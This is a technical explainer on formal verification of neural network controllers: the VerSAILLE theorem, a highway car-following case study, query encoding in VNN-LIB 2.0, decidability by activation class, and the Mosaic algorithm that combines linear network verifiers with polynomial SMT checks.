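The invariant region for cruise control has no upper limit on the gap, but a network trains on a limited range of values and may return almost anything outside it. VerSAILLE therefore lets the engineer add a range R, for example a gap between 0 and 100 and a relative velocity between −200 and 200. The safety claim for the envelope becomes

init and R → [(ctrl; plant; ?R)∗] safe

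This follows from the original claim because a test can only remove runs. R is now true at the start of every round, so the verifier only has to search the part of J inside R.

However, the guarantee no longer covers a run that leaves the range. The test discards such a run even though it may be unsafe. Suppose the gap widens past 100 and stops growing at 250. The network, which nobody has checked at this distance, then accelerates at full power towards the car in front. By the time the gap is back to 100, it is closing at 173 and the braking distance is 150, so the car can no longer avoid a crash even though it is back inside the checked range.

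A limit on velocity leaves out no real cases if the car cannot physically exceed it. The gap, however, can exceed its limit, because another car can drive away. The engineer can sometimes prove that the system never leaves the range, as with the toy networks, which never pass p = 10. Otherwise a fallback controller has to take over at the edge. It still takes over in time, because J is true when the car leaves the range, and full braking is safe whenever J is true.

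Limits on the output need similar care. The cruise control query of Teuber and colleagues assumes that the commanded acceleration lies between −100 and 100, so an output of −150 does not count as a counterexample. If the car's software then cuts this value to −100, the car accelerates at full power in a state where nobody has checked that action. The engineer can avoid this by making the cut part of the network. The expression

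−100 + ReLU(x + 100) − ReLU(x − 100)

leaves x unchanged between the limits and replaces it by the nearest limit otherwise. With this as the last layer, the verifier checks the value that the car actually receives.

### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies to feed-forward networks whose activation functions have finitely many pieces, where a formula determines which piece applies. In the broadest class, each piece is a *Noetherian function*, which is a polynomial over a finite list of analytic functions whose derivatives are polynomials in the variables and those functions. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is Noetherian because its derivative is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and so is tanh(x), which equals 2σ(2x) − 1. Formulas of dL can contain Noetherian functions, so the mirror exists for these networks too.

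| Network class | Example of an activation function | Is the check decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise Noetherian | sigmoid | not in general |
| Piecewise polynomial | x² | yes |
| Piecewise linear | leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero | yes |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | yes |

Each class contains the ones below it. The search algorithm of Teuber and colleagues works for piecewise linear networks, and NCubeV implements it for ReLU networks.

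A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. If the network is piecewise polynomial and J and F are polynomial, then J, F and the description of the network use only addition, multiplication and comparison. The check is then a single statement of real arithmetic, and Tarski showed in the mid-twentieth century that an algorithm can decide every such statement. Teuber and colleagues describe their result as a special case of one by Prebet and Platzer, who showed that refinement is decidable for a fragment of hybrid programs.

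The sigmoid uses the exponential function, which Tarski's algorithm does not cover. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable, and the question was still open when Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) published *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. They proved that verifying networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. One direction is easy, because all of these activation functions can be written with exponentials. For the other direction, they translated statements about exponentials into questions about networks.

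For sigmoid networks, *Verisig* (2018) proves that the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This is a conjecture in number theory about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. If the network has a single hidden layer, mild assumptions about the weights are enough without the conjecture. Relaxing every constraint by a small tolerance δ also makes the problem decidable. A report of "no counterexample" is then still reliable, but a reported counterexample may satisfy only the relaxed constraints.

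No algorithm can answer every query for the whole Noetherian class. The class includes sine, and sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. A query about a network with sine units on an unbounded region can therefore encode the question of whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution, which no algorithm can answer for every equation.

A particular sigmoid network can still pass, since the theorem only requires a sound verifier that succeeds on it. Some networks also belong to an easier class than they seem to. Many networks that choose between several actions end in a softmax layer, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax does not change which score is highest, so if the controller always takes the top action, the engineer can remove the layer and check an ordinary ReLU network.

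## Writing the condition as a query about inputs and outputs

The VerSAILLE theorem requires a proof that no input satisfies "J and not F". For the toy car, an engineer can type this formula into almost any verifier. For a realistic controller, the formulas from KeYmaera X include quantities that are neither inputs nor outputs of the network. They also use metres where the network uses scaled numbers, and they contain squares and nested alternatives that most verifiers do not accept. The highway study by Prebet and colleagues shows how to convert such formulas into queries about the network's inputs and outputs.

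### The highway model

The model has two cars of length L in a single lane. The network controls car 1, and car 2 drives ahead of it. The model treats the cars as points at positions x₁ and x₂, so they collide if the points come closer than L. Their speeds v₁ and v₂ stay between 0 and a limit V. Car 2 may brake at any moment with a deceleration of up to B, while the brakes of car 1 deliver a deceleration between b and B. (The paper writes decelerations as negative numbers; here b and B are positive.) When a car stops or reaches the speed limit, the model sets its acceleration to zero, so a braking car never reverses.

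The envelope lets car 1 choose any acceleration that passes a safety test and otherwise makes it brake at a rate of at least b. Prebet and colleagues also proved the case where car 1 drives in front and the danger comes from behind. To an observer moving at speed V, a car that accelerates to V looks like a car that brakes to a standstill, so the same argument works with accelerations in place of decelerations. When they checked the network, they used only the case where car 1 is behind.

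### From three scores to an acceleration

The network's three scores are y₁ for braking, y₂ for idling (holding the speed) and y₃ for accelerating. The highest wins, and ties go to the slower action:

- brake if y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₁ ≥ y₃
- idle if y₂ > y₁ and y₂ ≥ y₃
- accelerate if y₃ > y₁ and y₃ > y₂

Prebet and colleagues proved that the second envelope refines the original one. If braking wins, the second envelope picks any deceleration between b and B, because the score determines the action but not how well the brakes grip. If idling wins, it sets the acceleration to zero. It then discards the run unless car 1 is braking or the acceleration passes the original safety test. The original envelope can reproduce every remaining run because it can choose any acceleration that passes the test, and its fallback includes every deceleration between b and B.

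### Variables the network never sees

ModelPlex turns the second envelope into a monitor condition over the positions, the speeds, the scores, car 1's acceleration before and after the decision, and the clock. The loop invariant adds car 2's acceleration. The accelerations and the clock are not among the network's inputs or outputs, so the theorem has to show that the invariant implies the monitor condition for every combination of their values. Network verifiers do not handle such "for every" statements about variables outside the network.

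Prebet and colleagues removed the extra variables by explicitly assuming that the software around the network translates the winning score into the right acceleration and keeps the clock correctly. They also fixed car 1's place behind car 2 and gave the accelerate action a single value, A.

The invariant loses its extra variables for a simple reason. It has to be true between decisions as well, so it takes into account the acceleration that car 1 is currently holding and the time left until its next decision. Car 1 must be able to keep that acceleration for that long and still brake in time. At the deadline, the time left is zero and the old acceleration no longer matters. Before the deadline, the invariant is at least as strict as it is with no time left. A state that satisfies it for any values of the hidden variables therefore also satisfies the version with no time left, which mentions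 only positions and speeds:

0 ≤ v₁ ≤ V and 0 ≤ v₂ ≤ V, and
x₁ + L ≤ x₂, and
x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

The middle line means that the cars do not overlap now. The last line compares their stopping points, where v₁²/(2b) is the braking distance of car 1 with its guaranteed brakes and v₂²/(2B) is that of car 2 at full force. The middle line is still needed because cars that already overlap can have stopping points that are far apart, as when car 1 is stationary and car 2 is two metres ahead, moving at 40 metres per second.

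The monitor condition becomes

braking wins, or
idling wins and x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + Tv₁ + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B), or
accelerating wins and x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(Tv₁ + AT²/2) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

Braking needs no test because it is safe everywhere in the region. The condition for idling differs from the region's condition only by the term Tv₁, the distance car 1 covers at constant speed before its controller can choose again. Car 2 has no such term because in the worst case it starts braking immediately. The condition for accelerating uses the longer correction from the section on envelopes.

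The study sets V = 40, T = 1, L = 5 and A = B = 5, with b either 5 or 3. If both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the distance x₂ − x₁ has to exceed the following values:

| Winning action | b = 5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 m | 65 m |
| Idle | 35 m | 95 m |
| Accelerate | 70 m | 151.7 m |

The values for braking form the edge of the region, so weaker guaranteed brakes shrink the region and increase the distance every other action requires.

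Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that, under their assumptions, the simplified condition is equivalent to the original one with its extra variables. The simplification therefore keeps the safety guarantee and causes no additional false alarms. The equivalence proof took 105 seconds, longer than their other seven proofs combined.

Some false alarms occur because the accelerate case of the original condition ignores the speed limit. At 40 metres per second the model sets any positive acceleration to zero, so accelerating has the same effect as idling. If both cars drive at this speed and b = 5, the condition requires a distance of more than 45 metres for idling but more than 90 for accelerating. A network that chooses to accelerate at a distance of 60 metres therefore fails the check, even though idling would pass and have the same effect.

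The assumptions about the surrounding software can also be wrong, as one was in the highway simulator. In the configuration supplied with the case study, the brake action only lowered a target speed by one step. A car driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. A proof about the network's scores would not have shown that this car slowed down, so Prebet and colleagues trained new networks with a configuration in which the actions set the acceleration directly.

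### Scaled inputs and further cars

Networks train better on small numbers, so the surrounding software divides the inputs by fixed constants. Here it divides positions by 5V = 200 and speeds by 2V = 80, and it gives the position and speed of car 2 relative to car 1. The network therefore receives s = v₁/80, g = (x₂ − x₁)/200 and d = (v₂ − v₁)/80 where the proof has speeds and positions. With b = 5, the last line of the region becomes

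640s² + 5 < 200g + 640(s + d)²

and the idle case adds 80s on the left.

A mistake at this step is easy to make and hard to notice. If an engineer forgets the scaling and writes the requirement that the cars be at least 5 metres apart as g ≥ 5, no input satisfies it, because the scaled distance never exceeds 1. The verifier searches an empty region, finds no counterexample and reports that the network is safe, whatever its weights are. The equivalence proof in KeYmaera X does not catch the mistake, because it is about distances in metres, and the engineer configures the scaling in the verifier.

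The network also receives the states of up to three more cars, which are not in the two-car model. Each car's inputs include a number that indicates whether the car is present, along with its sideways position and speed. In the single-lane check, the sideways values are zero. For the cars further ahead, Prebet and colleagues assume that each car is slower than the next one in front of it, because car 2 can then avoid a crash with car 3, for instance by braking hard.

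This assumption leaves out a common danger on a motorway, the end of a traffic jam. If car 3 is slower than car 2, the check does not cover the network's action, even if the same action would be unsafe with only two cars on the road. If car 2 hits car 3, it may stop much faster than its brakes allow, which breaks the two-car model as well. Nothing in the model ensures that the assumption continues to hold, so a fallback controller would have to take over when it fails, as with the range limits in the previous section. Prebet and colleagues present the assumption as provisional.

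### Which output is the largest

With three scores, the rules stating which is largest are short. The aircraft networks of Teuber and colleagues choose among nine pieces of advice to the pilot, such as to climb or descend at a certain rate, and with that many options, the way the query expresses "the largest" affects how much computation the search takes.

A straightforward encoding compares the outputs in pairs. Nine outputs give 36 comparisons, and a search that decides each comparison separately may have to go through all 9! = 362,880 possible rankings. Almost all of this work is unnecessary, because the monitor's verdict depends only on which output wins. For any given winner, the other eight outputs can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 ways, all with the same verdict.

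Teuber and colleagues therefore treat "output i is the largest" as a single atom (an indivisible part of the formula). The search then distinguishes nine cases instead of 362,880. Each atom stands for eight linear inequalities, yᵢ ≥ yⱼ for every other output j, so a verifier for linear constraints can still handle it.

When two outputs tie, these inequalities treat both as selected. For the highway network, this is slightly stricter than the real rule, because the software chooses the slower action in a tie. The check remains sound, since it includes every action the car can take. At worst, it reports a counterexample at an exact tie where the software would have chosen a safe action.

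### Normalised linear queries

Verifiers such as nnenum and Marabou accept only *normalised linear queries*. Such a query consists of a list of linear constraints on the inputs, all of which must be true, followed by a list of alternatives. Each alternative is itself a list of linear constraints that involve the outputs, and at least one alternative must be true in full. The verifier looks for an input that satisfies the query, so the query has to describe a counterexample. For the toy car it is

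p > 0 and p ≤ 10, and p + v ≤ 0

with two input constraints and a single alternative.

The highway condition does not fit this form because it contains squared terms. These terms involve only inputs, since the network's choice enters only through the comparison of scores. The cruise control condition fits even less well because its end-of-interval test contains (v + Ta)², which multiplies the input v by the output a and also squares a.

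The other obstacle is the logical structure. In the highway study, a counterexample is a state in the region where

idling wins and the distance is too short for idling, or
accelerating wins and the distance is too short for accelerating.

Here each alternative comes with its own condition on the inputs, while a normalised query has one list of input constraints for all alternatives. The engineer can write two queries, one for each line. However, every distance that is too short for idling is also too short for accelerating, so the verifier would analyse the network twice on the shared part. With both cars at 30 metres per second and b = 5, it is better to divide the distances so that they do not overlap:

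| Distance | Unsafe winners |
|---|---|
| 5 to 35 m | idle, accelerate |
| 35 to 70 m | accelerate |
| above 70 m | none |

Each of the first two rows is a normalised query, and the last row needs no query at all.

Doing this by hand soon becomes impractical. The monitor condition for cruise control has only three options and one output. Rejecting the option a = B leaves two possibilities, a < B or a > B, and rejecting the other two options leaves three and four, so multiplying out the brackets gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 alternatives. Some of these are contradictory, such as those that require both a > B and a < −A, and someone has to find and remove them.

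Teuber and colleagues' aircraft queries contain up to 112 distinct atoms, nested up to nine levels deep. They calculated that simple rewriting, which the tool DNNV uses, could produce up to 39 trillion queries here. Their algorithm, Mosaic, needs about 19,000 because it first divides the input space and then collects the unsafe outputs for each part, as in the table above.

### The standard language and its second version

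Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file, a common exchange format, and the query from a VNN-LIB file. The VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample through assertions about the network's inputs and outputs. If no input makes all the assertions true, the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", and the network has passed.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists several gaps in version 1 of the language as reasons for a new version. Version 1 had no precise grammar, so the developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It had no formal definition of what a query means, so no one could prove that a tool handles queries correctly. It did not distinguish real numbers from the rounded numbers that computers use, and it allowed only one network per query, with one input and one output array.

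Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. After a line with the version number, the toy car's query now looks like this:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input P real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (> P[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= P[0] 10.0))
(assert (<= (+ P[0] W[0]) 0.0))
```

The declaration gives each array a name, a number type and a size. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and a type checker rejects an index outside the declared size. The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds its results. This type suits a VerSAILLE query because the dL proof is also about real numbers.

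The formal semantics defines a query as a function that takes networks and returns true if some input satisfies all the assertions, and false otherwise. Defining this precisely is difficult because ONNX has no formal semantics and changes with every release. Roy and colleagues solve this by listing what VNN-LIB needs from a network format, such as its number types and the function each network computes. Each ONNX version can then have its own definitions without a change to VNN-LIB. They also formalised the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda, which rules out internal inconsistencies.

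A query in version 2.0 can refer to several networks and to the values in their hidden layers. An engineer could use such a query to compare a retrained controller with its predecessor. If the query declares that the two networks have the same structure, the verifier can reuse information it has computed about one for the other.

The status of polynomial conditions has changed too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe version 1 as a part of linear arithmetic. Version 2.0 has the same arithmetic symbols as version 1, but its grammar explicitly allows the product of any two expressions, and Roy and colleagues count nonlinear arithmetic among the advanced features that a verifier may support or decline. For a highway network with the four inputs position, s, g and d, in this order, the last line of the region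 becomes

```
(assert (< (+ (* 640.0 X[1] X[1]) 5.0)
           (+ (* 200.0 X[2])
              (* 640.0 (+ X[1] X[3]) (+ X[1] X[3])))))
```

Version 2.0 still does not allow quantifiers in assertions, and every variable must belong to a declared network. The highway model's accelerations and clocks therefore could not appear in a version 2.0 file either, and the simplification in KeYmaera X is still necessary.

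### Which tools accept such queries

A standard that can express a polynomial does not give a verifier the ability to reason about it. In their comparison, Teuber and colleagues described the tools as follows:

| Tool | Polynomial constraints | Any and/or structure |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum, Marabou | no | no |
| DNNV | no | yes, by rewriting into many queries |
| Vehicle | no | no |
| NCubeV | yes | yes |

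That comparison dates from 2024. In 2025, Prebet and colleagues still wrote that classical verifiers supported neither feature, and they used NCubeV for the highway condition.

Version 2.0 makes such information easier to keep current. Every conforming verifier has a command that reports its capabilities, and the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered verifier, runs this command and stores the answer. An engineer can search the database for tools that handle polynomial arithmetic. Roy and colleagues say that the teams behind several leading verifiers, which they do not name, have committed to the new version, but a verifier can conform to the standard without supporting polynomials. They also planned version 2.0 benchmarks for the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, which was scheduled for July in Lisbon (*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding,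 2026).

### Mistakes in the query

A verifier's answer applies only to the query it received, however good the verifier is. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that people can hardly check queries written in VNN-LIB. They use the example of robustness, which requires that small changes to an image cause only small changes in the output. This takes one line in mathematical notation, but the VNN-LIB version 1 file for a small image has a couple of thousand lines because it lists every pixel separately. Whoever writes the file also has to negate the requirement by hand, since the verifier searches for violations. Vehicle's documentation page *Verifying a specification* also describes such queries as very difficult to write or read, and adds that one property often has to become many queries.

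Controllers have far fewer inputs than image networks, so their query files are shorter, but the logic and the units are hard to get right. Swapping X[2] and X[3] in the polynomial assertion above, for example, would exchange the distance and the speed difference. The type checker would accept the result, because both are real numbers and both indices exist.

Mistakes that remove states from the search are harder to notice than mistakes that add them. When states are added, the verifier tends to report strange counterexamples, which the engineer will investigate, but removing states makes the network more likely to pass, so nobody has a reason to look. As a partial safeguard, the engineer can run the query without its output constraints. The verifier should then find an input at once. If it finds none, the region is empty, as with the forgotten scaling. This test does not detect a region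 that is too small but not empty.

A more thorough remedy is to generate the query from a readable specification. In the specification language Vehicle, the engineer writes the requirement in physical units together with the scaling, and the compiler produces the queries. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between physical quantities and the network's numbers the *embedding gap*. They split a proof about a whole system into three steps: the network has some property, that property implies a second one in physical units, and the second property implies that the system is safe. In the highway study, NCubeV checks the network's property, the scaling belongs to the second step, and the VerSAILLE theorem covers the third.

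Neither Vehicle nor NCubeV handles every step for the highway car. In the 2024 comparison, Vehicle accepts only normalised linear properties, which excludes braking distances. NCubeV accepts the polynomials needed for braking distances, but the engineer still has to set the scaling by hand.

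## The Mosaic algorithm: an exact search with polynomial constraints

Mosaic, the algorithm of Teuber and colleagues, combines a linear network verifier with a solver for polynomial arithmetic. It replaces each polynomial, such as the one for braking distance, with straight-line bounds that the linear verifier uses to search the network. The polynomial solver then checks only the places where the verifier reports a problem. Used alone, the verifier would report false counterexamples near every curve, and the polynomial solver would run out of time or memory on networks of realistic size.

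| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Linearise | The query with its polynomial atoms | An equivalent query that also contains linear bounds |
| Split | The enlarged query | Pieces of the input space, each with one normalised linear query and some leftover polynomial conditions |
| List | One linear query and the network | All counterexample regions, each with the affine function that the network computes there |
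| Filter | One region and the leftover polynomial conditions | A real counterexample, or a proof that the region contains none |

A network with a single ReLU unit is enough to follow all four steps. It controls the car from the cruise control example, with B = 100, T = 0.1 and v between −50 and 0:

a = 100 − 20·ReLU(−v/2 − 12.5 − p)

The network brakes fully (a = 100) unless the gap p is below −v/2 − 12.5. The line p = −v/2 − 12.5 touches the curve p = v²/200 at v = −50 and lies below it everywhere else. The network therefore brakes less than fully only outside the invariant region, where a crash is unavoidable. The correct verdict is "safe", but a search using only linear bounds does not reach it.

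### Linear bounds next to every polynomial

The invariant region contains the atom p ≥ v²/200. Between v = −50 and v = 0, the curve v²/200 lies above its tangent at v = −25 and below the chord that joins its two ends. This gives two implications:

p ≥ v²/200 implies p ≥ −v/4 − 3.125
p ≥ −v/4 implies p ≥ v²/200

The tangent gives an *over-approximation*, which is true in every state where the atom is true and in some others. The chord gives an *under-approximation*, which is true only in states where the atom is true. At v = −40, for example, the exact limit is a gap of 8. The chord shows that gaps of 10 or more satisfy the atom, and the tangent shows that gaps below 6.875 do not. The bounds leave gaps from 6.875 up to 10 undecided.

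Mosaic adds both implications to the query and keeps the polynomial atom. The implications are true in every state within the range, so the enlarged query has the same solutions as the original.

Both directions are necessary because the query, "J and not F", includes the polynomial constraints in J as requirements and those in F in negated form. For instance, holding speed requires p + 0.1v > v²/200, and the query looks for states where this is false. In those states, the chord gives the linear bound p + 0.1v ≤ −v/4.

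Mosaic finds such bounds automatically with a method that Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) developed in *OVERT* for closed-loop verification. OVERT introduces extra variables to break a long expression into simple operations, then encloses each one-variable function, such as a square, between tight piecewise linear bounds. A product xy has two variables, so OVERT shifts x and y to make them positive, rewrites their product as exp(log x + log y), and bounds the exponential and the logarithms separately.

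Once Mosaic has eliminated the extra variables, the bounds consist of linear expressions joined by "max" and "min". If the switch from one expression to the other depends on a single variable, Mosaic treats the two sides of the switching point as separate cases. For several variables, Teuber and colleagues derived one linear bound. Suppose that within the range f exceeds g by at most F, and g exceeds f by at most G, with F and G both positive. Then

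max(f, g) ≤ (F·f + G·g + F·G)/(F + G)

(The constant printed in the paper is slightly different; this one solves the equations from which the paper derives it.) The right-hand side is at least g because subtracting g from it leaves F(f − g + G)/(F + G), which is never negative when f − g is at least −G. The same argument works for f. For example, max(x, 0) with x between −1 and 3 has F = 3 and G = 1, so the bound is (3x + 3)/4, the straight line from 0 at x = −1 to 3 at x = 3.

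All these bounds require finite limits on the inputs and outputs, since no straight line stays above v² for every v. The range R from the VerSAILLE theorem supplies these limits.

Mosaic computes one set of bounds for the whole query. If one part of the query required p ≥ v²/200, another required p < v²/200, and each were approximated separately, the strip between the tangent and the chord would fall in both approximations. The verifier would search it twice, and with many polynomials this duplication can grow exponentially. With shared bounds, the strip is a separate piece that the verifier searches once.

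### One query for each piece of the input space

The enlarged query is still a nested formula. Mosaic uses two kinds of solver to split it up. A *SAT solver* looks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. It treats each atom as an independent true/false variable, so it may set both v > 50 and v < 10 to true. An *SMT solver* also handles the arithmetic and can rule out such a combination. NCubeV uses PicoSAT for the logic and Z3 for the arithmetic.

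The algorithm runs in a loop:

1. The SAT solver proposes truth values for the atoms, and the SMT solver checks that real numbers can produce them.
2. Mosaic fixes the values of all linear atoms that mention only inputs. Together, these atoms describe one piece of the input space. Teuber and colleagues call it an *azulejo*, after the painted tiles.
3. An inner loop finds every possible combination of the other linear atoms on this piece. Each combination becomes one alternative in the piece's normalised query.
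4. Another inner loop collects the possible combinations of polynomial atoms and stores them for the filter.
5. Mosaic moves on to the next piece until none is left.

If a combination is impossible, the SMT solver finds a subset of its atoms that contradict each other, and the SAT solver then avoids every other combination that contains this subset.

In the example, the tangent and the chord divide the states into three parts. Below the tangent, the atom p ≥ v²/200 is false, so these states lie outside the region and need no query. Above the chord, the atom is true, so the linear query describes the region exactly. In the strip between them, the atom can be true or false, so Mosaic keeps it for the filter and sends only the linear conditions to the verifier.

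No two pieces overlap, because any two differ in the truth value of at least one atom. This matters because nnenum computes all the outputs that the network can produce from a set of inputs before comparing them with the unsafe outputs. One pass through the network is therefore enough to check any number of unsafe alternatives on the same piece.

Rewriting the formula into many separate queries, as DNNV does, loses this advantage. So does *DPLL(T)*, the standard method inside SMT solvers, in which a SAT solver proposes one combination at a time and a specialised solver for some theory T accepts or rejects it. If a network verifier took the place of the specialised solver, it would analyse the same inputs again for each unsafe set of outputs. Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with three input pieces and seven unsafe regions, for which DPLL(T) needs seven calls to the verifier and Mosaic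 needs three. (The verifier NeuralSAT also uses DPLL(T), but with a theory solver built for networks.)

For real queries, Teuber and colleagues counted the following, with the coarsest setting for the bounds:

| Query | Combinations that the logic allows | Combinations possible for real numbers | Mosaic queries | Arithmetic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 | 261 |
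| Collision avoidance after "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 | 11,400 |
| Collision avoidance after "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 feet per minute" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 | 78,500 |

The last query has 110 atoms in its linear part, with about 10³³ possible combinations of truth values. The and/or structure of the formula reduces these to 39 trillion, and arithmetic rules out all but 66,700 of them. Grouping the remaining combinations by input piece leaves 19,000 queries.

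Most of the reduction therefore comes from discarding arithmetically impossible combinations. Grouping contributes a factor of 3.5 here, and between 3.4 and 5.8 across the ten queries that Teuber and colleagues counted. DNNV would also discard the impossible combinations, but only after generating them, which is infeasible when there are trillions. Mosaic instead checks the arithmetic while it builds each combination, and it needed only 78,500 checks. Grouping still matters because each query it saves would require a full analysis of the network.

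### Listing every region where the network may fail

The linear verifier now receives each normalised query together with the network. Mosaic needs a list that covers all counterexamples. Most verifiers look for only one, which would not be enough here because it may be an artefact of the bounds.

Such a list can be finite because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Any counterexample lies in a largest polytope (a set bounded by linear inequalities) on which the network computes a single affine function. Teuber and colleagues call this polytope, together with its function, a *counterexample region*. To construct it from a counterexample, one records which ReLU units are on and collects all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern.

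nnenum finds these regions by running the network on whole sets of inputs at once, as Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*. It stores each set as a *star set*, which contains all points c + Gα for a fixed vector c, a fixed matrix G and any α in a polytope P. At the start, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P is the piece of input space, so α is simply the input.

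A layer with weights W and constants b turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, and leaves P unchanged. nnenum then goes through the layer's ReLU units one by one:

- If a unit's sum is never negative on the set, nothing changes.
- If the sum is never positive, the unit's output becomes zero.
- If the sum can have either sign, nnenum splits the set in two along the plane where the sum is zero, and continues with both halves.

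After the last layer, each remaining set corresponds to one on/off pattern of the units. Its polytope P contains the inputs that produce this pattern, and the affine function c + Gα gives the network's output at input α. The number of patterns is usually far below the limit of 2^N for N units, because many units are always on or always off within a small piece.

In the example, nnenum starts with the strip between the tangent and the chord. The unit's sum, −v/2 − 12.5 − p, can have either sign there, so nnenum splits the strip. Where the unit is off, the network brakes fully, and the monitor condition accepts this. Where it is on, the network computes

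a = 350 + 10v + 20p

on a triangle with the corners (p, v) = (9.375, −50), (12.5, −50) and (6.25, −37.5). One of its points is p = 10, v = −50, where the network brakes at only 50. Outside the region the monitor condition accepts nothing less than full braking, so the verifier reports the triangle as a counterexample region.

The original algorithm of Bak and colleagues stops as soon as one set reaches an unsafe output, so Teuber and colleagues had to adapt it to continue the enumeration past that point. This extra enumeration is one reason an unsafe network can take longer to check than a safe one. Prebet and colleagues note that NCubeV is often quicker at proving safety than at listing every counterexample. The version of nnenum described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) adds several levels of approximation to the exact sets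 and remains complete.

Any other complete verifier for linear queries can replace nnenum. Mosaic uses the verifier to find one counterexample, extends this point to its region, excludes the region from the query, and repeats until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. The loop ends because the number of patterns is finite, but each iteration may analyse much of the network again.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) offers a possible remedy, which is to record combinations of on/off states that the verifier has found impossible and reuse them in later queries about the same network. A combination that is impossible on one set of inputs is also impossible on every subset, so the method should suit this loop, in which each query covers part of the previous one. It would help less between pieces of the mosaic, because the pieces do not overlap.

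### A polynomial check without the network

The filter now brings back the polynomial conditions. For each region, an SMT solver looks for a state that

- lies in the region's polytope,
- satisfies the piece's linear query, and
- satisfies the leftover polynomial conditions,

with the region's affine function in place of the network. If there is such a state, it is a real counterexample. If there is none, the region is *spurious* and Mosaic discards it.

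For the triangle in the example, the polynomial condition is p ≥ v²/200. At p = 10 and v = −50, the linear bound requires a gap of only 9.375, so the verifier accepted this state as in the region. The true requirement is 12.5, so the state is outside the region.

One false point does not rule out a real counterexample elsewhere in the triangle. A real counterexample would have to satisfy v²/200 ≤ p < −v/2 − 12.5, which implies v² + 100v + 2,500 < 0, or (v + 50)² < 0. No real number v satisfies this, so the triangle contains no real counterexample, and Mosaic correctly reports that the network is safe.

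The filter has to test whole regions because testing a single state can miss a real counterexample. If 12 replaces 12.5 in the network, it computes a = 340 + 10v + 20p when the unit is on. The state p = 10, v = −50 is still spurious, but the same polytope now contains a real counterexample at p = 11.6, v = −48. This state lies inside the invariant region because the braking distance is 11.52. The network brakes at 92 there, and after 0.1 seconds the gap is 7.26 but the car needs 7.53 to stop.

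The SMT problem stays small because the affine function replaces the whole network. For cruise control, the solver has two unknowns, p and v, whether the network has one ReLU unit or 256, as in the larger network that Teuber and colleagues trained. Without the affine function, the problem would need extra variables for the units, as in the nondeterministic mirror. In the collision avoidance study, only three inputs vary: the relative height, the aircraft's own vertical speed, and the time until the two aircraft meet.

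Teuber and colleagues state that the size of the SMT problem does not depend on the network. This is true of the number of unknowns, which is the main factor in how much computation polynomial arithmetic takes. But the number of inequalities describing the polytope can still grow, since each split adds one. A larger network may also produce more regions, and so more of these small problems.

The filter would make the answer correct even without bounds for the polynomials. When Teuber and colleagues tried the search without bounds on the 256-unit cruise control network, the verifier returned 5,658 spurious regions and the search took 228 seconds. The coarsest bounds reduced this to 1,889 regions and 87 seconds. Finer bounds made the search slower. The next setting left 5,604 spurious regions and took 300 seconds, and the finest left 1,306 and took 139 seconds. Teuber and colleagues suspect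 that finer bounds create more queries, and that their treatment of "max" and "min" sometimes loosens the result.

In one collision avoidance scenario, the network advises a pilot who was previously told not to climb, while the other aircraft flies level. The linear search reported counterexample regions, so approximation alone could not have settled whether the network was safe. The filter showed that all of these regions were spurious, which proved the network safe in this scenario. Teuber and colleagues conclude that an earlier method based on handmade approximations cannot prove this result.

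### Why no counterexample is lost and none is invented

To see that Mosaic is sound, follow a real counterexample through the algorithm:

1. The linear bounds are true in this state, so it satisfies the enlarged query.
2. Every atom is either true or false in this state. These values place it in one piece and make at least one of the piece's alternatives true, so it satisfies that piece's linear query.
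3. The verifier's list covers every input that satisfies the linear query, so one of the regions contains the state.
4. The filter cannot discard this region, because the state itself solves the filter's problem.

If Mosaic reports "safe", there was therefore no counterexample within the range.

Completeness follows from the filter. Mosaic reports "unsafe" only after the SMT solver has found a state that satisfies both the linear and the polynomial conditions. The affine function agrees with the network everywhere in the region, so the action computed for this state is the network's actual output. The algorithm also always terminates, because there are finitely many combinations of atoms and finitely many patterns of units, and each of the filter's queries is decidable by Tarski's result. In the worst case, though, the running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

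In practice, the search can lose its completeness when the solver has a time limit. For an airship controller, Teuber and colleagues gave the SMT solver four seconds per problem. They obtained an exhaustive list of potentially unsafe regions, but the solver confirmed a concrete counterexample in only 72 of them. Keeping undecided regions on the list is sound because Mosaic then never discards a region without proof.

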